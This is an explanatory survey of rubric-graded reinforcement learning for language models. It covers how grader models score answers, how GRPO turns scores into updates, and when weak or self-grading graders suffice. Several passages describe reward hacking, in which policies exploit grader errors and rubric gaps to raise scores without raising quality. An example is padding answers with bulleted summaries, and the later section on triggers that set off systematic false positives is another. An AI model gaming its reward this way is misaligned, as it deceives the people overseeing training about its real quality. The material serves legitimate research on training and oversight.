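# Weak graders and self-grading in rubric-graded reinforcement learning

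## How a rubric grader produces the training signal

Rubric-graded reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks whose answers no simple program can check, such as giving medical advice or summarising a field of research. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. A grader model (also called a judge, verifier or critic) marks each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and training adjusts the policy to earn higher marks. The policy learns about quality only through these marks, so it matters a good deal how capable the grader is compared with the policy, and whether the two are separate models.

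The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gave part of that work to a language model. To judge harmlessness, the model picked the better of two answers according to one of about ten written principles. A preference model learned from those choices, and the policy trained against the preference model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) also tried training without a separate preference model, by having a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Criteria written for individual prompts came into use as rewards around 2025, for example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026)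 treats the older principles and the newer rubrics as the same kind of object, differing in whether the criteria are set in advance for all prompts or written for each one.

### The rubric and the grader

In this setting, a rubric is a set of weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the finest-grained kind as a list of yes-or-no items, where the grader decides whether an answer does something, not how well. One training question from Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why the first dose should only partly correct the acidosis. A "pitfall" item about the danger of overcorrection has a weight of −1.

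The grader is usually an ordinary language model prompted to grade. It receives the question, the policy's answer and either one criterion or all of them at once, and judges whether each criterion is met. It may also receive material withheld from the policy. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) gave their grader the passage of the scientific document behind each question, while the policy had to answer without it. They compare the grader to an examiner with an answer key. A grader with such material presumably needs less knowledge of its own, so its capability depends partly on the material it receives.

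### One training step

In the same experiment, the policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The grader was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, and its weights stayed frozen during training. At each step the policy received 64 questions and wrote 32 answers to each, which differed because a language model picks its words partly at random. The grader then scored all 2,048 answers against rubrics of five to ten criteria.

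Turning verdicts into a reward takes only a weighted average. Suppose a rubric has k criteria with weights w₁ to wₖ, and let cⱼ be 1 if the grader judges criterion j met and 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earned:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

With positive weights, r lies between 0 and 1, which puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale. To handle negative weights, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) counts a negative item as earned when the answer avoids the fault, and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. Bhattarai and colleagues let the grader give partial credit for a criterion, and some systems show the grader the whole rubric and ask for a single overall score.

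A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, since the question may have been easy or hard. Many of these systems therefore use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt and computes its advantage:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

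An answer that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer more probable, and does the reverse for answers below the average. To keep the changes small, the algorithm caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and it penalizes the policy for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. The process then repeats, with the updated policy answering the next prompts.

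In this basic form, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. The algorithm receives one number per answer, with no record of which criteria or sentences produced it. A wrong verdict on one criterion therefore changes how much training raises or lowers the probability of the entire answer, including the parts that were fine.

### A worked example

A rubric might have three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and a policy might write two answers. Answer A meets the first and third criteria, so it should get 7 points out of 10, a reward of 0.7. Answer B meets only the second, so its reward should be 0.3. The group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1. If the grader mistakenly credits B with the first criterion too, B's reward rises to 0.8, the mean rises to 0.75, and the standard deviation falls to 0.05. A's advantage is then −1 and B's is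 +1.

| | Criterion 1 (weight 5) | Criterion 2 (weight 3) | Criterion 3 (weight 2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct grading | met | not met | met | 0.7 | +1 |
| B, correct grading | not met | met | not met | 0.3 | −1 |
| A, after the mistake on B | met | not met | met | 0.7 | −1 |
| B, after the mistake on B | met (wrong) | met | not met | 0.8 | +1 |

One mistake has swapped the two advantages, so the update now makes the worse answer more likely and the better one less likely. The mistaken gap between the scores is only 0.1, compared with the correct 0.4, but the update is just as strong because dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap in a group of two into advantages of ±1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the general effect among GRPO's trade-offs: when nearly all the answers in a group are right, or nearly all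 are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages are larger. If all the scores are equal, the group contributes no training signal.

Many grading mistakes do no harm in this example. If the grader had wrongly credited B with the third criterion, B would have scored 0.5, still below A, and the advantages would not have changed. Failing to credit a criterion that a response meets can be as bad as the mistake in the table. If the grader misses the first criterion in A, A scores 0.2 against B's 0.3 and the order flips again.

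The figure of ±1 assumes the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers. The sample standard deviation divides by one less than that number and gives about ±0.71. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, identifies this choice, group size and the diversity of rewards as factors that affect how informative the estimate is. The reversal happens under either convention.

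In a larger group, the same mistake on B harms A less but also affects the other answers. If the group includes two more answers that each deserve 0.5, correct grading gives A an advantage of +1.41, B −1.41, and the two added answers zero. With the mistake, the advantages are about +0.58 for A, +1.35 for B and −0.96 for each added answer. Training still reinforces A, though less than B, and now pushes against two answers that the grader scored correctly.

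### Grading errors and reward hacking

The mistake in the table is a false positive, meaning the grader credited something it should have rejected. Overlooking a criterion that an answer does meet is a false negative. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both for several candidate graders by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that later served as their main policy. On medical prompts, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were false positives and 6.8% were false negatives. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. Qwen3-30B-A3B had 37.1% false positives and 1.0% false negatives, which is close to approving answers without checking them. These percentages are shares of all verdicts. The chance that a grader credits a criterion the answer fails is higher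 than its false-positive percentage, because that chance is calculated only over the failures.

Splitting the score over several criteria partly protects it against random grading errors. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on different criteria are independent, of equal size and zero on average, the noise in the total shrinks as the effective number of criteria grows. That number is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For weights of 5, 3 and 2 it is 100/38, or about 2.6, which is less than three because the heaviest criterion carries half the weight. They also point out that errors do not average away if they are systematic or correlated across criteria.

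To see whether errors are distorting training, researchers grade the same answers twice. The training reward comes from the grader that trains the policy. The reference reward comes from a reference judge that plays no part in training, which may be a stronger model, a panel of models, a human or an exact check. If both rewards rise, the policy is probably improving. If the training reward rises while the reference reward stalls or falls, the likely explanation is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content.

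A gap between the two rewards is evidence about the grader only as far as the reference judge is right. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the members of their panel with human graders, the members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1 (a measure of agreement that runs to 100), which is about how well human graders agree with each other. Reward hacking can also happen without a grading mistake. If a rubric leaves out something that matters, such as a penalty for false statements, a policy can exploit the omission and score well even with a flawless grader.

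Many of these experiments use HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 physician-written criteria, which a language model uses to grade answers. Researchers mostly test on it, though Gunjal and colleagues also trained on part of it.

### Which model grades which

The obvious arrangement is for a stronger model to grade a weaker one. Bhattarai and colleagues used a 20-billion-parameter grader to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 to label preferences for a policy built on the extra-small version.

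The grader can also be weaker than the policy. A developer may choose a small grader because it costs less to run, or the policy may start out weaker than a frozen grader and surpass it during training. Mahmoud and colleagues use "weak" in a different sense. They call GPT-4o-mini a weak verifier because the panel often disagrees with it, which does not imply that it is less capable than the 7-billion-parameter policy it trained.

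A third option is to use a frozen copy of the policy as the grader. Lee and colleagues tried this on helpful dialogue, using the policy's initial checkpoint to rate responses from 1 to 10. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 66% of the time. The ratings did not use a rubric, but the result shows that training can help even when the grader starts out no better than the policy.

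Finally, the live policy can grade itself, so the grader changes with every update. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such a system for tasks that are hard to verify. The network that writes the answers also grades them using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a related scheme. *DRACO* (2026), which concerns agents on long tasks, includes a variant where the policy replaces GPT-5.4 as the grader. In a replay of the grading calls, the policy applied a given rubric nearly as well as GPT-5.4 but was less good at the grader's two other jobs. The comparison used GPT-5.4's own output as the standard, so it measures agreement with GPT-5.4 rather than correctness.

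Cost is one reason developers do not always use a stronger grader. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, at $0.15 per million input tokens, as the grader in training and kept Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $3, for periodic evaluation. A grader that costs 20 times as much is easier to afford for occasional tests than for scoring every answer at every training step. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite price as one reason weak graders remain common.

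The grader's speed also matters. Grading calls took up most of the running time in the setup of Bhattarai and colleagues, so they ran 32 grading workers in parallel. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an 8-billion-parameter grader that writes out its verdicts needed 10.7 times as much grading time as a 1.7-billion-parameter one whose verdicts come from a small classifier reading the model's internal state. One partial remedy is to use the stronger model to write the rubric, which it has to do only once. Bhattarai and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write the questions and rubrics and used a smaller GPT-OSS model for the repeated grading.

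In 2022, Bai and colleagues made it a condition that the supervisor's capability keep pace with that of the model it supervises. A developer training the most capable model in existence cannot get a better one to grade with, however much time or money it spends. It has to use a weaker grader, a copy of the policy, or the policy itself.

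## What makes a grader weak, and why a weak one might be enough

How well a grader can train a policy stronger than itself depends largely on what the grader is weak at. "Weak" can refer to at least three abilities.

Solving ability is how well the grader would do if it answered the prompts itself. People usually mean this when they compare a small model with a large one. Criterion accuracy is how often the grader correctly judges whether an answer meets a stated criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini weak in this sense. Discrimination is how well the grader separates good answers from bad ones among those written by the policy it is training. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, discrimination is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader that accepts everything scores 0.

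A grader can have one of these abilities and lack another on the same question. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144, from a 12-by-12 square, and one of the paper's rubrics puts 80% of its weight on a criterion requiring that number. A model that could not have solved the problem can still check for "144", so its solving ability is low but its criterion accuracy is high. If the policy improves until all of its answers end in 144 and differ only in whether the reasoning is valid, the grader still applies the criterion correctly, but the criterion no longer helps it tell the answers apart.

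A model that solves problems well can also grade badly. Xie and colleagues describe a grader with 1.7 billion parameters (1.7B) that was given a one-line answer saying that stars release energy by fusing hydrogen into helium. The criterion also required an explanation that fusion converts mass into energy. The answer left this out, but the grader marked the criterion as met. The missing fact is standard textbook material, and the model may well have been able to state it, but it failed to compare the answer with the criterion.

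### The argument for weak graders

Reports of success with small graders tend to rest on some version of this argument:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing it, so a model can grade work it could not have done.
2. Where checking takes knowledge that the grader lacks, the rubric can supply it.
3. Training does not need accurate scores. It needs the better answers in a group to score higher than the worse ones.
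4. A grader that can do this before training can still do it later, when the policy has changed.

If all of these premises hold, a grader can be worse than the policy at solving the tasks and still improve the policy. The premise about later training often goes unstated, but without it the argument only shows that a weak grader can help early in training.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Grading is clearly easier than solving when the grader has something to check against. A grader doesn't need to know geometry to compare the final answer to a geometry problem with an answer key. Without a key, the grader has to follow the solution and find any faulty step, which can take about as much skill as solving the problem.

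*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, most of them on mathematics. In one of those studies, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of the right answers on a set of maths problems and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language model grading the same problem set rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Discrimination, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was about 0.90 for the program and about 0.50 for the model.

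The trouble is worse on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a grader without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. A policy that has become better than its grader will presumably be ahead mostly on hard problems, so the premise is least reliable where a weak grader most depends on it.

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, to write open-ended answers to medical prompts, using four different graders. In one set of runs, the grader saw only the prompt and the answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 10. In the other set, it also saw a rubric written for that prompt but still gave a single rating.

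| Grader used in training | Policy score, rating without a rubric | Policy score, rating with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% |

Without a rubric, the three graders at the top trained about equally good policies, and the 7B grader, which is the same size as the policy, trained a worse one. So the grader's ability mattered when it had no rubric, at least at the bottom of the range. With a rubric, the 7B grader no longer had this disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini's lead in the last column may be partly an artefact, because Gunjal and colleagues say they also used it to judge the trained policies. Among the other graders, larger ones did not consistently train better policies with a rubric.

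### Knowledge supplied by the rubric

A well-written criterion can let a grader check an answer by reading it, without already knowing the subject. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about why water expands when it freezes. If the criterion requires "a scientifically accurate explanation", the grader has to know the explanation. If it requires the answer to say that hydrogen bonding causes the expansion, the grader only has to find that statement. The paper calls a criterion constitutive if it contains the knowledge needed for grading, and presupposing if it relies on the grader to have it.

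Each of four graders agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 more closely on constitutive criteria than on presupposing ones. Average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.72 on 5,327 constitutive items and 0.61 on 59 presupposing items. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few presupposing items.

Agreement between graders does not establish that training with them produces a better policy. Gunjal and colleagues come closer to testing that. They kept the policy model (Qwen2.5-7B) and the training grader (GPT-4o-mini) the same, varied the material the grader worked from, and tested the resulting policies on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. The policy scored 23.9% when the grader had no material beyond the prompt, and 31.7% when the grader had a reference answer for comparison. With rubrics written by a language model, the policy scored 32.0%,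 or 35.9% if that model had seen a reference answer. With rubrics written by physicians, it scored 34.8%.

The grader's solving ability was the same in all these runs, yet the result varied by 12 points, which is good evidence for the premise. Part of the range may come from the policy learning to suit GPT-4o-mini, which graded both training and evaluation, but it is hard to see why this would favour rubrics written with a reference answer over rubrics written without one. The rubric writer's ability also made a difference. Without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2% and Qwen-7B-Instruct's to 31.9%.

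If the rubric contains the knowledge needed for grading, a bigger grader should add little. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the grader while keeping the rubrics fixed. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the final results. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model's score rose from 68.6 to 71.9 with Qwen3-32B as the grader, 71.2 with Qwen3-235B and 70.4 with Sonnet 4.6. On a Chinese legal benchmark, it rose from 37.1 to 42.8, 41.3 and 41.3, respectively. The model trained with Sonnet 4.6 as the grader did not score highest on either benchmark, even though Sonnet 4.6 was also the final judge.

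This shows that a 32B grader can match much larger ones when the rubric is specific. It is less informative about graders weaker than the policy, because the grader had as many parameters as the policy and came from a newer generation of Qwen models. The contrast with the 235B model is also smaller than it looks, because that model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters on each token.

Li and colleagues tested graders much smaller than the policy. In their method, a single Qwen3-8B policy both answers prompts and writes the rubrics, and a separate frozen grader applies them. Training alternates between the two jobs every 50 steps. The policy first learns to write answers that score well, then learns to write rubrics that make the grader score a preferred answer above a rejected one. Typically, the preferred answer is recent and the rejected one is from 20 to 100 steps earlier, on the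 assumption that the policy has improved since then.

Because the grader is small, the rubric writer gets more reward when its criteria are easy to check. Over training, the share of its criteria that contained a specific expected value, such as a number or formula, rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. The 144 in the rectangle rubric is one such value. A rubric for a writing task changed from headings such as "Keyword Frequency" to a requirement that each paragraph use the word "innovation" at least twice.

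They then repeated the procedure with graders of six sizes. The middle column below gives the trained policy's average result on 12 benchmarks. A program can check the answers on most of them, so the training grader did not judge the outcome. The last column gives the grader's accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a grader scores the best answer highest.

| Frozen Qwen3 grader | Score of the trained 8B policy | Grader accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
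|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% | 22.1% |
| 1.7B | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| 4B | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| 8B | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| 14B | 69.0% | 67.6% |
| 32B | 67.7% | 66.5% |

The best policy was trained with the 1.7B grader, which is about a fifth of the policy's size. Li and colleagues suggest that larger graders cope better with vague criteria, which would reduce the need for the rubric writer to be precise. That may be right, but the 1.7B grader's lead in the table is not clear enough to need an explanation. The policy trained with the 14B grader scored 0.3 points lower, and there is no trend across the sizes in between. About 2.0 of the 2.8 points separating the 1.7B and 4B runs come from two coding benchmarks. With the 1.7B grader fixed, changing the prompt and reward for rubric writing moved the average between 66.9% and 69.5%, nearly as wide a range as the one in the table.

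The safer reading is that grader size made little difference here, perhaps because the reward's quality depended mostly on the rubrics, or because these benchmarks respond only weakly to the reward. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Li and colleagues consider the 0.6B grader too small to apply rubrics reliably, yet the policy trained with it finished only 1.4 points behind the best. But a bad enough reward did lower the average, which fell to 59.7% when they trained the policy with a conventional reward model that gives a single score and uses no rubric.

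The source of the rubric's knowledge also matters. Gunjal and colleagues drew it from reference answers, and Zhang and colleagues drew it from four stronger models. In *EVOLM* it comes from the policy's own network. If that network gets the area of the rectangle wrong, its rubric will probably contain the same wrong number, and a grader of any size can apply the criterion correctly and reward the mistake.

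### Reading a verdict from a small model's activations

Even with a good rubric, a very small model may be unable to output the right verdict. Xie and colleagues found that it helps to get the verdict without having the model output it. They compared three methods on the same Qwen3 models: having the model output 1 or 0, comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and reading the verdict from its internal activations with a small classifier called a probe.

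A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state, and recomputes that list in every layer. The hidden state of the last token can draw on everything that came before it. For the probe, the prompt contains the question, the policy's answer and one criterion, and ends by asking whether the answer satisfies the criterion. The model processes this prompt but writes nothing. The probe takes the last token's hidden state h from one chosen layer and computes

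p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. The result, p, lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability that the answer meets the criterion. In the reward formula, p replaces the usual 1 or 0 for that criterion.

GPT-4o labels example answers "yes" or "no", and training adjusts only w and b so that p is high for the "yes" cases and low for the "no" cases. The language model stays frozen. Xie and colleagues chose the layer by testing each candidate on separate data. The probe they used for reinforcement learning needed 3,766 labels, which cost about $2.43.

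The 1.7B model's written verdicts on held-out answers to science questions agreed poorly with GPT-4o's, with a macro-F1 of 0.443. Comparing "Yes" with "No" gave 0.449, and the probe gave 0.835. The written verdicts erred mostly on the generous side, with 33.7% of them false positives and 4.2% false negatives. The same model was therefore a poor grader or a fairly good one depending on how its verdict was read, even though its ability to solve problems had not changed.

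The layer-by-layer results leave some doubt about whether the small model represented answer quality internally but failed to express it in its written verdicts. A probe on the first layer, before the network had done much processing, already reached 0.738, and the best layers reached only about 0.84. Half the answers in this test were the dataset's reference answers and the other half came from Qwen3-4B, so some of a probe's agreement could have come from style or length. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families, the same probe's agreement fell to 0.741, still far above the 0.394 for written verdicts.

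They then used the probe to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a policy more than twice the grader's size. GPT-4o scored the results on 100 science prompts. The untrained policy scored 0.232. Training with the 1.7B probe raised it to 0.643, and training with the written verdicts of an 8B grader raised it to 0.594. The small grader did about as well as the large one, but it is unclear whether it did better, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662) overlap heavily.

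The probe-trained policy clearly improved on the untrained one. In a blind comparison, an annotator from the research team preferred the probe-trained policy on 72 of 100 prompts and the untrained one on 6. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

This experiment comes closest in this section to a weak grader improving a stronger policy, but a stronger model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o supplied the labels used to train the probe. The probe could fairly be called a low-compute approximation of GPT-4o within this one domain.

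Every policy in these comparisons of graders was a Qwen model, which is a further reason for caution. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a maths benchmark, against 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and benchmark contamination is one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, a Qwen policy that improves under a weak grader may not have learned from the grader's verdicts.

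### Ranking answers within a group

All these comparisons of graders used GRPO, so a mistake that changes every score in a group equally has no effect on training. If none of the answers is well organised but the grader credits them all for it, each total rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. The grader only has to be right about the criteria on which the answers differ.

The effect of uneven mistakes is easy to work out for a grader that gives 1 or 0. Let f be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and m the chance that it rejects a right one. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − m and a wrong one earns f. The gap between them is

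(1 − m) − f = 1 − m − f

which is the grader's discrimination. A lenient grader with f = 0.4 and m = 0 has a discrimination of 0.6, and so does a strict grader with f = 0 and m = 0.4. In both cases right answers beat wrong ones on average, and training should move in the right direction, with a weaker signal than a perfect grader would give. If the discrimination is zero, the verdicts carry no information about quality. Below zero, they favour the wrong answers.

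This supports the claim that training needs only a ranking, but the calculation assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. If the grader is more likely to accept wrong answers with a particular feature, the policy may learn to produce that feature.

Real graders tend to be either too lenient or too strict. When Zhang and colleagues had people check 100 verdicts, DeepSeek-V3.1 had made 25 false positives and no false negatives, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made 1 false positive and 18 false negatives. Their rates of agreement with the human labels, 75% and 81%, don't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

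Sometimes even a perfect grader cannot rank a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asked what testosterone level is safe for men. They had a model narrow the question, and it produced one about the limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria in the resulting rubric, so the group provided no training signal. They then rewrote the question as a scenario about an athlete's blood test, and 10 of the 13 criteria in the new rubric separated some answers from others. Whether a grader can tell answers apart therefore depends on the prompt and the rubric as well as on the grader.

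A grader can also fail to rank answers because it gives them all nearly full marks. Xie and colleagues also built a probe on the 8B model, and on fixed answers it agreed with GPT-4o better than the 1.7B probe did (0.864 against 0.835). But it was the worst training grader they tried, with a final policy score of 0.506. In eight groups of four answers from late in training, the 8B probe scored every answer above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. GRPO can still turn differences of a few ten-thousandths into large advantages, so the policy may have been learning from noise. Because these measurements come from late in training, we can't tell from them whether the 8B probe scored answers this uniformly from the start or only after the policy learned to write answers it scores highly.

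Gunjal and colleagues tested graders of several sizes on 3,027 pairs of answers. Each pair consisted of a HealthBench answer that clinicians had approved and a version that OpenAI's o3 model had deliberately made worse, for example by removing a safety warning or adding outdated information. Rubrics helped graders of every size to prefer the better answer, and helped the smallest ones most. But a deliberately damaged answer is easier to identify than most worse answers. During training, the grader has to compare answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and these may differ only slightly.

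In a harder test, Li and colleagues collected answers to HealthBench questions from an 8B research model at two stages of its training, and had GPT-4.1 rank them using the physicians' rubrics. They then checked how often Qwen3-1.7B ranked a pair the same way when it used machine-written rubrics. Its ranking matched GPT-4.1's on 58.4% of pairs with rubrics from their trained writer, and on 52.5% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. Guessing would match on about 50%. On a second benchmark, of research questions, the figures were 59.3% and 51.0%.

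These numbers are low for a grader that is supposed to rank answers correctly. Training could still be useful, because a slight but consistent preference for better answers can add up over thousands of comparisons. But the numbers suggest that a 1.7B grader's performance on easy criteria, such as finding "144" or counting a keyword, is a poor guide to how well it can grade medical advice.

### Accuracy as the policy improves

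Most of the accuracy figures above come from a fixed set of answers. During training the answers keep changing, and the grader may be less accurate on the new ones.

The clearest warning is Gupta and Joshi's result for a grader without reference answers. As the model producing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the grader rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17. Discrimination can't exceed this share, so with the strongest model it was at most 0.17, even if the grader accepted every right answer.

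This is probably because strong models make fewer obvious mistakes. Their remaining wrong answers are more plausible and tend to be on problems that are also hard for the grader. If so, a weak grader would gradually become less useful as the policy improved, and a test before training would not reveal this decline.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to rubric grading. The measurements compared different generators outside reinforcement learning, whereas a policy in training is a single model that changes under the grader's influence. Gupta and Joshi treat the decline as only a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer. A rubric may offer some protection. If the criterion requires the number 144, a wrong answer of 150 is as easy to reject from a strong model as from a weak one. A criterion that requires sound reasoning gives no such protection. The premise is therefore more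 plausible for constitutive criteria than for presupposing ones, though even a constitutive criterion stops being useful once all the policy's answers satisfy it.

High accuracy before training doesn't guarantee a good policy either. The conventional reward model that Li and colleagues tried was 86.4% accurate on RewardBench 2, well above any grader in their size comparison, but it trained the worst policy in their study. They attribute this to the policy over-optimizing a fixed standard.

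Gupta and Joshi cite two studies whose results go against the idea that a weak grader is generally enough. In one, graders with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it had been at the start, while those with 92% or more improved it. In the other, which used code problems, the best validation reward was 0.704 with a 4B grader and 0.871 with a 30B one.

But the 81% figure does not hold everywhere. The 8B grader whose written verdicts Xie and colleagues used for training had a macro-F1 of only 0.609 against GPT-4o on fixed answers. Macro-F1 is a different measure from accuracy, but this score is low, and the policy's score still rose from 0.232 to 0.594. This may be because the reward averaged six or more verdicts per answer, so some of the grader's mistakes cancelled out.

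## Which grader errors a policy can learn to exploit

When a grader makes the same mistake on every answer with a certain feature, averaging several verdicts does not remove the error, and training makes the feature more common if the mistake rewards it. Training against two graders with the same error rate can therefore produce very different policies.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

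*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A grader with random errors might accept 30% of wrong answers, and nothing in the prompt or the answer would help predict which ones. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on some property of the prompt or the answer. A grader that accepts every answer containing a particular phrase makes systematic errors, and so does one that rejects every right answer in French.

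If the grader's errors are random, it accepts the same share of wrong answers however the policy writes, but if they are systematic, that share can rise or fall during training as the policy learns to produce or avoid the property the errors depend on.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger (the property that sets it off) often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the grader. For example, if a grader accepts anything written in Finnish, a policy that never writes in Finnish won't learn to exploit that error.

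### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 0 to the rest. Its discrimination (J) is 0.6, the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers.

When GRPO turns rewards into advantages, subtracting the group mean leaves this gap unchanged, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, rescales it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, therefore get

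average advantage of right answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ

If half the answers in a large group are wrong, the mean reward is 0.6, σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, and the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is about 1.22. With a perfect grader the gap would be 2, so training with the noisy grader moves in the right direction at about 60% of the speed. It keeps doing so because the errors are random, which means the grader's pass rates stay at 0.9 for correct answers and 0.3 for wrong ones.

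For the share p of answers that are wrong, Rad and colleagues derive

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. As long as the policy writes both right and wrong answers, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, however small J is. If J is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Random noise that leaves J positive affects only how long learning takes.

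They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming problems. Unit tests gave the true verdicts, and they flipped some verdicts at random before using them as rewards. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
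| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction correctly. The claim that noisy runs end up as good as clean ones is less certain, because training stopped before the curves leveled off. The claim also depends on leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. With that penalty, the equations predict that the policy's final accuracy depends on J, so noise would lower it too.

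At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, probably because they make σ larger. When about 87% of answers are wrong, a grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards so many of them that J/σ is only about 0.68. For a grader that rejects 70% of right answers, J/σ is about 1.55. These values are for large groups, and the difference is smaller in the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used.

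Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest that tolerance for random errors varies considerably. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. In a third study, with a drift penalty and a fixed training length, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

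### What a trigger does to the calculation

Suppose the grader in the example also accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 2% of the wrong answers contain it. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is then 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.314, and J falls from 0.6 to 0.586. Someone who measured J before training would see almost no difference.

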